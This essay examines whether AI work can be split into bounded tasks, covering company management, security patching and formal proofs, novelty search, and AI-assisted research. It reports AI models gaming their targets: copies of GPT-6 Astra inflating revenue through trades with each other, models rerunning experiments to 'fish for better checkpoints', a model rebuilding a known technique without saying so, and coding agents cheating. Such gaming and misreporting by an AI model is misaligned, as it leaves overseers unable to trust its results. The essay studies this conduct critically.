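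Revaluing the stock at market prices on the last day made these trades rare, but two copies of GPT-6 Astra found another method. Before the end of the period, they stopped selling their specialty coffee to shops and instead sold it to each other at the highest price the valuation allowed.

Each combination was run only three times, so the exact counts could easily have been different. The instructions were also unusually permissive. Adding one sentence, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, stopped the inflated trades. The models then pursued the target by legitimate means, including selling coffee below cost. That breaks no rule, but a company that does it for long will fail, so the target was still flawed even without the fraud.

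### Who decides what the company does next?

Somebody still has to choose the targets and change them when they work badly. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* gives this role to people. Competing AI systems propose plans and criticize one another's. People choose one with advice from other AI systems, and specialized systems carry it out as bounded tasks with set authority and resources. People can then use an assessment of the results to revise the methods and the aims. In an earlier version of the idea, Drexler gave the example of planning a trip, where the bounded task is making the reservations.

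An online shop could set its prices this way. One AI system might propose cutting prices to attract customers, and another might propose raising them to pay for faster delivery. The owner picks a proposal, then gives a pricing system three months, a range of permitted prices and an advertising budget. When the three months are over, the owner looks at complaints and stock as well as revenue, and decides what to do next. The company continues, but no AI system has the job of keeping it going or increasing its profits indefinitely.

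As in his airliner example, Drexler's precedent is how people already organize large projects such as Moon missions. He also expects that giving AI systems opposing roles, such as proposer and critic, will make it hard for them to work together toward an improper goal.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo expects this arrangement to end because it is inefficient. He sees no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI system's strategic advice or another's execution of it. The separate systems would then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with the goal "maximise shareholder value", which can never be finished. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats, so their dispute is mainly about whether companies will keep people in charge.

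In Ngo's argument, a chief executive is mainly a source of better decisions. Owners may also want someone who can change the company's aims and answer for its conduct, and better advice doesn't make that less valuable. But a chief executive who approves every recommendation contributes little of either. The disadvantage of keeping a person in charge also depends on how often that person has to decide. Choosing a plan every three months would delay a company very little, while approving every price change could lose it customers. Barak and Edelman's comparison of a human-led firm with an all-AI one also depends on how much the human helps or hinders the firm.

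The simulations suggest that the condition in Ngo's argument doesn't hold yet. In Business Arena, a strategy devised by people and carried out by software easily beat models that devised and carried out their own. But models are improving quickly, so this result is a poor reason to expect chief executives to keep their jobs. In E-Commerce Bench, Claude Fable 5 finished with about three times as much money as Claude Opus 4.6.

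Drexler recommends giving the opposing roles of proposing and criticizing plans to different models, and two results support this. In Project Vend, the AI chief executive was a weak check on a shopkeeper that used the same model. In CoffeeBench, a second copy of GPT-6 Astra accepted trades that Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused. But Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash also differed from GPT-6 Astra, and they usually accepted the trades under a revenue target. A critic therefore needs a reason to object as well as a different underlying model.

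None of these tests compares a company whose owner chooses among AI-written plans with one that AI runs alone. That comparison would settle most of the dispute, but it would have to follow both companies past the date when the AI systems expect scoring to stop. Otherwise, the company that most damaged its long-term prospects might get the best score.

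## Can security be maintained through tasks that end?

A company's accounts show at the end of the year whether it made money, but no comparable record shows whether its network stayed secure. Staying secure means that no attack succeeds, so a single known break-in shows that the company failed, but a period with no known break-ins doesn't prove that it succeeded. The goal also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, so nobody can write a complete checklist for it.

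Security also differs from most maintenance because it has an opponent. The nurse who stacked vaccines against the cooling plate wasn't looking for the engineers' mistake, but an attacker would be. Suppose a network has 100 possible ways in and its defenders have closed 99. An accident that strikes one at random has a 1 percent chance of hitting the open one, but an attacker who tries all 100 will get in.

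An AI agent whose goal is to ensure that no attack ever succeeds would always have more to do, such as inspecting more machines or taking more control over what their users may do. Drexler's concern about goals of indefinite duration therefore applies to security, and it is a good reason to assign security work as tasks that end.

### Four jobs that finish

| Job | Test of success | What the test leaves out |
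|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | The testers attacked the agreed systems for the agreed time and reported what they found. | Other systems, and flaws the testers missed |
| Patching to a deadline | Every affected machine has the fix by the due date. | Flaws nobody has reported, and intruders who got in before the fix |
| Response to one incident | The intruder has no access left, and the systems work again. | Hidden access the team didn't find, and the next intruder |
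| Periodic review of monitoring | The monitors ran, and staff dealt with every alert. | Attacks that set off no alert |

In a penetration test, a client pays people to attack its systems. The testers only have to make their best effort, so they can do the job and find nothing, but a better tester may later find flaws they missed. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws fixed in Firefox in 2025. Claude was searching a program for flaws rather than attacking a live network, but in both cases finding no flaws doesn't prove that there are none.

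A client can estimate what testers missed by hiring two teams that work separately. Suppose each team finds 20 flaws, and 5 of them are found by both. The second team has found a quarter of the flaws the first team found. If it has also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 80, and the two teams together have found 35. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

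Patching has a clearer test. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency (CISA, 2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer the rest. The deadline depends on whether the machine is open to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control the attack gives them. VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* lists deadlines of 3, 14 or 60 days, with the least risky flaws left until the next upgrade. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported one such deadline on a Tuesday in October, for flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites worldwide.

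A patch keeps out new intruders but doesn't remove one who is already inside. According to CyberScoop, agencies must therefore also check for an earlier break-in when a flaw meets all four risk criteria.

New security tasks keep arriving. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* counts 1,814 flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers have used, with due dates from November 2021 to December 2026, or nearly one a day. Some flaws are added late. compliancehub.wiki (2026) reports that two of the six flaws CISA added on 26 August dated from 2015, so they had no deadline on the list until then. Other flaws have no patch to install. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629.

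Incident response ends when the team believes the intruder has gone, which is hard to verify. Rebuilding a machine from a clean copy is often safer than searching it for every hidden way back in. An incident can close with questions unanswered. In November 2026 a person familiar with a breach of an unclassified CIA system told the Associated Press that the agency had resolved the issue. But it wasn't clear who was responsible or what information they had obtained.

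Security monitoring is continuous, but it can be checked through reviews that end. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's approval program for cloud services, is making new rules on detecting and reporting vulnerabilities mandatory by 7 December. An auditor can check on a given day whether a provider follows such rules, but can't check whether the monitors have missed an intruder.

A year without alerts is good evidence that a network has no intruder only if the monitors can detect most intruders. Suppose one in ten similar networks has an intruder, and monitoring has a 20 percent chance of catching that intruder each month. After 12 months without alerts, the chance that someone is inside falls from 10 percent to 0.8 percent. If half of all intruders use methods that the monitors can't detect, it falls only to 5.6 percent, and more months without alerts can't bring it below 5.3 percent. A useful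 review therefore tests the monitors as well as checking their records, for example by having a penetration tester break in quietly to see whether anyone notices.

### Proving that an attack can't work

Formal proof is the strongest way to turn part of security into a job that ends. A proof can cover every possible input to a program, including inputs nobody has thought of, while a penetration tester tries only some attacks. The job is an achievement goal, and it is finished when a program called a proof checker accepts the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it.

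Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned the expected result of each test into a statement about all inputs up to a certain size:

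$$\text{for every input } x \text{ smaller than 64 MB, } P(x) \text{ exits normally}$$

Here $P$ is the compiled test program. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit rules out crashes, failed internal checks and memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Attackers often use such errors to take over a machine. There are more than $2^{500,000,000}$ possible inputs under 64 MB, so testing can't try them all. The proof doesn't cover larger files.

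Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. In some cases, the statement was false until Claude patched a library.

The project took a few weeks. By comparison, *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. The comparison somewhat favors the newer work, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. Even so, clients are becoming able to order a proof that only a specialist team could have attempted a few years ago.

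Like the refrigerator controller, a proved program depends on assumptions about its surroundings. The 123-library proofs use mathematical models of Linux and RISC-V, a type of processor, and each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. A program could still fail on a real chip that departs from the model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) lists the assumptions behind a similar proof for x86, the processor type in most PCs. They include a specific processor, an operating system that doesn't refuse certain requests for memory, and no outside interference with the program.

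A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler, which translates it into machine instructions, makes no mistakes. Both projects avoid this assumption by proving properties of the compiled program. But each proof then covers only that compiled version. Leip quotes Anthropic acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, so their copies are not the ones Claude proved safe.

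The choice of which property to check matters most. A login program that accepts every password may never crash, so a test that looks only for crashes could miss the flaw. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs, meaning that the software breaks implicit rules for how it should work. It notes that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

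Proving richer properties requires researchers to specify more. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used AI to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that an outsider can't learn the secret two users agree on when they connect. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. The checker can confirm that the proof matches those lines, but not that they describe what Signal's users need. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model.

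Flaws can also lie just outside the proved code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports fuzz-testing a compression program verified in the language Lean. The testing found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof had not covered.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate such proofs, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next vulnerability. Galois sells formal verification, but the argument is sound for any kind of flaw that a proof rules out. A proof doesn't help against an attacker with a stolen password, who needs no flaw in the software. When programmers change the code, they need a new proof.

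### Finished work that expires

Security work can also become outdated when the system hasn't changed. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers multiplied to make a key. The record for the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes how AI coding agents helped people break the record twice in September. Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one on 19 September.

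Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit key for secret-key encryption, which an attacker could break by trying up to $2^{74}$ keys. Weis said that many organizations with large collections of data-center processors could now break 1,024-bit RSA keys. Most current systems use at least 2,048 bits, so the records don't directly threaten them.

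An engineer who installed a 1,024-bit key 20 years ago may have met every standard of the time. The real criterion was that no attacker could feasibly factor the number behind the key, and other people's progress has made that false. Replacing the key would protect future messages, but an attacker who recorded the old ones may be able to read them.

Quantum computers threaten longer RSA keys too, so governments and companies are moving to methods based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on the security of these methods. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger.

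Such an algorithm can be alarming in theory without breaking any key in use. A typical quasi-polynomial formula is $n^{\log_2 n}$, where $n$ is the size of the problem. At $n = 1{,}024$ this gives $2^{100}$ steps, which is far fewer than the $2^{1{,}024}$ steps of an exponential algorithm but still impractical. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the new attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advised organizations to continue moving to the new methods. On 3 December NIST, the agency that sets the standards, said it remained confident in them.

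The same uncertainty affects formal proofs about encryption. Signal's method for starting a conversation relies partly on lattices, and a proof that it keeps a secret normally assumes that some mathematical problem is too hard for an attacker to solve. If someone solves that problem, the proof will still be valid but will no longer show that the method is secure. A security job that depends on such an assumption therefore needs a date for rechecking the assumption.

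### When a patch causes an outage

Security jobs can also interfere with one another. Keeping a network secure usually includes keeping it available to the people who need it, but installing a patch can take the network down.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), describes how organizations are racing to patch flaws that AI has found, and how this can itself cause outages. An internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went offline on 17 November. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to patching after October's PHP alert, saying that some systems did "not come back up" as expected. The NSA said only that the network had gone down during "scheduled routine maintenance", which could have included the patching. CISA's three-day deadline can't have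 caused the outage, because the directive doesn't apply to intelligence agencies.

The pressure comes partly from the number of patches. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by one of Anthropic's models, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully.

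Testing a patch for longer makes an outage less likely but leaves the flaw open in the meantime. Suppose a break-in would cost a company €1 million and an outage €500,000. The table shows the combined expected cost, depending on how much each day of delay adds to the chance of a break-in.

| Days of testing | Chance of an outage | Expected cost if each day adds 2 points | Expected cost if each day adds 0.2 points |
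|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| 1 | 4% | €40,000 | €22,000 |
| 3 | 2% | €70,000 | €16,000 |
| 7 | 1% | €145,000 | €19,000 |

The company should test the patch for one day if attackers are active and for three if they are not. A security team judged only by how quickly it installs patches would do no testing, while an operations team judged only by uptime would test for the full week. Each team would meet its target but cost the company more. CISA's directive partly addresses this by allowing more time for less dangerous flaws.

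The daily risk can also rise once a patch is public. Google has reported that attackers use AI to identify a flaw from its patch, then attack machines that haven't installed it. Longer testing doesn't catch every fault. Microsoft traced its outage of 11 November partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, though it didn't say whether the fix was for security.

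Steinhauer hopes the number of patches will peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems in their software. That would ease the conflict, but companies keep writing new software with new flaws. In the meantime, a company can install a patch on a few machines first and continue only if those machines keep working. Someone responsible for both security and uptime still has to decide how long to wait before patching the rest.

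## Can a research field advance through tasks with stated goals?

Unlike a security team, which knows what it is trying to prevent, researchers often can't describe a discovery until they have made it, so nobody can write a test for it in advance. But a researcher's week consists largely of jobs that end, such as growing a batch of cells, fitting a model to data or reviewing a colleague's paper. Whether a field can advance through these jobs depends on how well somebody can choose them.

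### Drexler's plan for biomedical research

Drexler uses biomedical research as his example of a very broad task. He quotes a draft of *The Value Learning Problem*, in which Nate Soares imagines a superintelligent system tasked with curing cancer without harming the patient. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources, filling the countryside with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments.

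Drexler replies that biomedical research is many tasks, which he sorts into four groups:

| Area | Tasks and participants |
|---|---|
| Scientific research | Developing techniques, carrying out experiments, modeling biological systems |
| Research direction | Allocating resources, managing projects, competitors and reviewers |
| Clinical practice | Patients, physicians, health services |
| Oversight | Citizens' groups, regulators, legislatures |

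Separate AI systems could take over the technical and managerial jobs. One might model how a tumor responds to a drug, another run the experiment that tests the model, and a third schedule the laboratory's equipment. A system that has to run one mouse experiment needs only some mice and a few weeks, so it would gain nothing from extreme measures such as kidnapping.

Laws and institutional rules already require people to oversee much of this work, especially experiments on living subjects and clinical use. Drexler therefore counts oversight as part of the task. AI could help the overseers by describing what each research plan would mean for patients and predicting which parts people would object to.

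Drexler found it hard to imagine developers building one generic system for all of biomedical research. A single language model can now do many jobs in the field, but people can still give it one limited job at a time.

Setting the research direction is the hardest part of his plan. Whoever allocates the money has to compare proposals by technical merit as well as by their costs and benefits to people. If the aim is a cure that may be decades away, judging technical merit means judging which proposal would bring the cure closer. Some AI researchers argue that nobody can do this reliably.

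### Novelty search

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that pursuing an objective can prevent a search from reaching it. Lehman and Stanley tested this with simulated robots in a maze, each steered by a small neural network. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly picked some networks, made slightly altered copies and tested the copies.

The usual method favors the robots that finish closest to the exit. This fails on problems that researchers call deceptive, such as a maze where only a wall separates a dead end from the exit. Robots that enter the dead end get high scores, while robots on the correct route get low ones because that route first leads away from the exit.

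Novelty search ignores the distance to the exit and favors robots that do something new:

1. The researcher chooses a description of behavior. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the point where the robot is when its time runs out.
2. The program compares each robot's final point with those of the other current robots and of an archive of earlier ones. It calculates the average distance to the $k$ nearest points.
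3. The robots with the highest averages become the parents of the next generation.
4. The program adds sufficiently novel robots to the archive, so going to the same place again earns less.
5. The search ends when a robot reaches the exit or the program runs out of trials.

The novelty of a robot $x$ is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

where $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are its nearest neighbors. With $k = 3$, a robot whose nearest neighbors finished 1, 2 and 3 units away scores 2, and one whose nearest neighbors finished 10, 12 and 14 units away scores 12. As robots fill the dead end, finishing there becomes less novel and the search moves elsewhere. The exit is still the success criterion, but it has no influence on which robots the program keeps.

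In an easier maze, both methods succeeded in all 40 runs. Novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the usual method about 56,000. In a harder, more deceptive maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the usual method in only 3. Choosing parents at random succeeded in 4, so rewarding robots for getting closer to the exit was no better than ignoring how they performed. Novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk, with an average distance of 4.0 meters compared with 2.9 for the usual method.

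*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* extends the argument to ambitious goals in general: "the more ambitious the objective is, the less informative the gradient". The gradient is the change in score that a search uses to choose its direction. It is a reliable guide for a robot one step from the exit of the maze, but not for one at the far end.

### Stepping stones and Picbreeder

Stanley's other main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed a visitor a set of computer-generated images, the visitor picked the most appealing, and the site produced altered copies of those. Visitors could also continue from pictures other people had published. Stanley once bred a picture of a car from another visitor's picture of an alien face, and the alien's eyes became the car's wheels. Someone trying to breed a car would have had no reason to choose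 the alien.

Woolley and Stanley, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, asked whether a search with an objective could find such pictures. They took images that visitors had bred and ran the same kind of algorithm with each image as the target, scoring every new picture by how closely it resembled the target. The algorithm failed to rediscover the images, and even the pictures that scored well tended to come from networks that had patched the target together piece by piece. In his dissertation on this work, Woolley (2012) explains that objective-based searches assume the intermediate steps will look more and more like the goal, "when in fact they often do not".

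Lehman and Stanley apply the same reasoning to science. In the 1960s the microbiologist Thomas Brock was studying life in Yellowstone's hot springs when he found a bacterium that thrives in very hot water. One of its enzymes later made it practical to copy DNA by machine, which is now routine in cancer research. A committee that funded only steps toward a cure for cancer would probably have rejected Brock's project. On this view, funders should collect interesting discoveries without asking where they lead, and set objectives only for modest goals already within reach.

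### How far does the argument go?

Novelty search still relies on what the researcher knows about the goal. In a maze, the robot's final position is a good description of its behavior because reaching the exit means finishing in a particular position. If the program described behavior by the robot's sequence of turns, it could keep finding new ways to spin on the spot. In cancer research, somebody would have to decide whether a "new" drug means a new molecule, a new target in the cell or a new effect on patients.

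Novelty search also weakens as the space of possible behavior grows. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the hard maze's outer wall, robots could always do something new by wandering farther away. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and the usual method in 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding measurements to the description of a robot's behavior also enlarges the space. If each measurement has ten possible values, two measurements allow 100 kinds of behavior and ten measurements allow 10 billion.

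The Picbreeder experiment shows that resemblance to a target picture is a poor guide to reaching it, but not that free browsing is a better way to reach a particular target. Woolley and Stanley chose their targets from pictures that visitors had already found, and free browsing would be very unlikely to produce the same pictures again. Visitors also judged every picture by whether they liked it, so the site had plenty of evaluation without a fixed objective.

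Later methods keep both variety and a measure of quality. In MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, the researcher divides the possible kinds of behavior into cells. The program picks a cell, makes an altered copy of the solution stored there and works out which cell the copy belongs in. It keeps the copy if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution. The program therefore keeps a slow hopping robot even when walking robots are much faster, as long as no other robot hops faster.

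Antoine Cully, Clune and colleagues used this method to build a map of about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk. When they damaged a leg, the robot tried gaits from different parts of the map and in less than two minutes found one that worked. Many of those gaits would have been useless to the undamaged robot, so a search for the fastest gait would have discarded them.

Recent AI systems apply the idea to computer programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) stores a varied collection of programs, uses language models to alter them and scores the results automatically. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 needs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Its best agent solved 50 percent of a set of SWE-bench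 problems, while the first solved 20 percent. Some of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, and a version of the system without the archive improved much less.

These results support the advice to keep candidates that currently look worse, but not the idea of abandoning scores, since both systems depend on them. The systems can therefore only do work that a program can score, which includes some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

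### Famous problems with exact statements

In October and November 2026, AI settled two questions that had guided whole fields. Each had a precise statement and a proof that a computer could check.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each of $n$ variables makes a certain kind of logical formula true. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method of solving it needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some fixed $c$ above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted this in October. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the time that the new algorithm takes, leaving out a smaller factor, as

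$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

However small $c$ is, this exponent falls below $cn$ once $n$ is large enough, but the required $n$ can be enormous. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent at $n = 1{,}000$ is about $1.05n$, which is no better than trying all $2^n$ choices. It falls to $n/2$ only when $n$ reaches $2^{256}$. The result therefore fully met its test but gave no one a faster way to solve a practical problem. Anthropic published its own refutation soon after OpenAI's, and Cook (2026) reported a simpler one a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

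The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most 1.1 million. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a proof language, and that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm that every step is valid.

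Alpöge did not publish a version in ordinary mathematical English. His attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true. Most had also hoped to learn why, but the success criterion for a proof doesn't include an explanation.

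### Do these proofs refute the case against objectives?

Solving a 167-year-old problem is about as ambitious as an objective can be, and Alpöge and Claude did it by working directly toward that goal. Another result from 2026 seems to weaken Lehman and Stanley's case even more. Mathematicians have long asked how many colors it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to prove that four are not enough. OpenAI's AI has now proved that five are not enough either.

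The AI proved that if any five-coloring exists, then one exists that is regular enough for the tools of measure theory, and that no such regular coloring is possible. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had assumed that the AI had found a larger network. The AI's approach to the fixed goal was new, and a search that only follows the gradient would have been unlikely to find it.

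But measure theory was already available to build on. Mathematicians had been studying measurable colorings for decades, and Kenneth Falconer had proved a result about them in 1981. Scientific American describes another AI proof as combining methods that people had already tried. The magazine suggests that AI companies keep finding "easy" problems that only seemed hard. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland adds that a reputation for difficulty can keep a problem unsolved by discouraging experts and students from working on it.

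Lehman and Stanley accept objectives that are within reach, so they could reply that these problems had come within reach by 2026. That may be true, but if every goal that somebody reaches counts as having been close, no success can be evidence against their claim. A fairer test would be to ask experts beforehand which goals are close, then see whether people or AI systems reach the others by aiming at them. The 2026 proofs surprised many experts, which counts against the strong claim that ambitious objectives are hopeless. But the proofs don't show that earlier mathematicians should all have worked on famous problems, since the AI systems drew on more than a century of work that had other aims.

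MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge started with an easier version of the problem, then steered Claude toward a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end. The final goal stayed fixed, but someone had to use judgment to choose the intermediate goals.

### When the score is noisy

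Most experimental results vary from run to run, unlike the verdict of a proof checker. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which this variation mattered. Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a technique for training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

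GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's improvement on a generous reading. It also slowed training. After Epoch adjusted for that and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the figure was 15 percent. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would make their methods look better, and their reasoning shows they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

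Suppose a method gains nothing on average, but its measured gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will then show a gain of about 1.5 points on average, and a client who sees only that run will think the method works. By contrast, rerunning a proof checker on a false proof doesn't change the result, so a model has to repair the argument to pass.

Newer models whose training data probably included the human technique still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the technique, though it didn't say so. Having the idea was not enough, because the models also had trouble carrying it out. This is only one comparison on one task, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than those of a year ago. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities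 are getting harder to measure.

### When there is no score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data given to a model has changed. Each agent had five days, later extended to six, along with $3,000 for its own use of Claude and processors for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a major conference.

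The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind works, which one reviewer called a "huge leap".

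The agents also had AI reviewers, who pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They needed to decide which faults were fatal, which the reviews didn't settle, and start again. Both agents finished with more than half of their Claude budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar faults, but they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. That may have encouraged the weak negative results, just as coding agents cheat more when they have no way to end a task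 except by succeeding.

In both papers, the human authors had already chosen the question. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, also has a scientist set the direction, because otherwise a weak paper could result from either a poor idea or poor execution. These studies therefore test whether AI can answer a question that an expert considers worth asking, which is easier than finding such a question.

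### Funding people instead of projects

Human researchers can also have too much direction. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compares two ways of funding American life scientists. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lasts three to five years and pays for a project with specific aims. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds a scientist for five years at a time, usually renews at least once, and encourages changes of direction. A scientist who fails the renewal review gets about two more years of funding to wind down.

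HHMI's support has a term, a budget and a review, but the scientist does not have to achieve a stated result. It resembles a commissioned novel, which has an end but no agreed test of success. Teams in DARPA's fixed-term programs, by contrast, must meet milestones.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists before appointment. After appointment, the HHMI scientists published 39 percent more papers than the others, and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations.

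They also published 35 percent more papers that attracted fewer citations than their own least-cited work from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks, but the evidence is weak because total output rose by about as much, so the share of such papers barely changed. By contrast, the share of top papers rose by about 41 percent ($1.96/1.39 \approx 1.41$).

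The comparison can't establish that freedom caused the difference. HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, and its selectors may have recognized promise that didn't show in publication records. HHMI also provides generous funding, which could raise output even with strict project goals. Citations are a proxy for importance. And all of these scientists were already exceptional, so the same freedom might do less for others. The evidence justifies an experiment in which a funder assigns the two kinds of grant, of equal size, by lottery among equally strong applicants.

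### Who chooses the next problem?

Solving a problem often produces others with equally exact statements. Many results in computer science assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, including a limit on how fast anyone can find the largest group of mutually connected points in a network. The refutation of the hypothesis removed the support for these limits, so for each one, researchers can look for a faster method or a different proof of the limit. OpenAI is working with Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study the refutation.

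Other work that follows has no such test. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, found most of OpenAI's recent proofs hard to read, even for experts, and expects people to spend a long time writing versions that explain them. AI may shorten that work. Gasarch's co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer account of one proof and got it. But a proof checker can't check whether an explanation is enlightening.

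AI companies currently choose many of the problems, and they have reason to prefer famous ones that their models can solve and a computer can check. This has been productive, but it favors fields with exact questions. Mathematicians who want an explanation, or biologists who want to know what lives in a hot spring, may get less help from AI because their success is harder to show.

Agents can also propose their own questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an autonomous system chose its question and wrote a paper in each of five runs. Two AI models then rated the papers and the questions. The models saw only the papers, not the code, data or records, so they couldn't check whether the experiments had happened as described. Their ratings also couldn't establish whether a question would lead to useful research, which may take years to learn.

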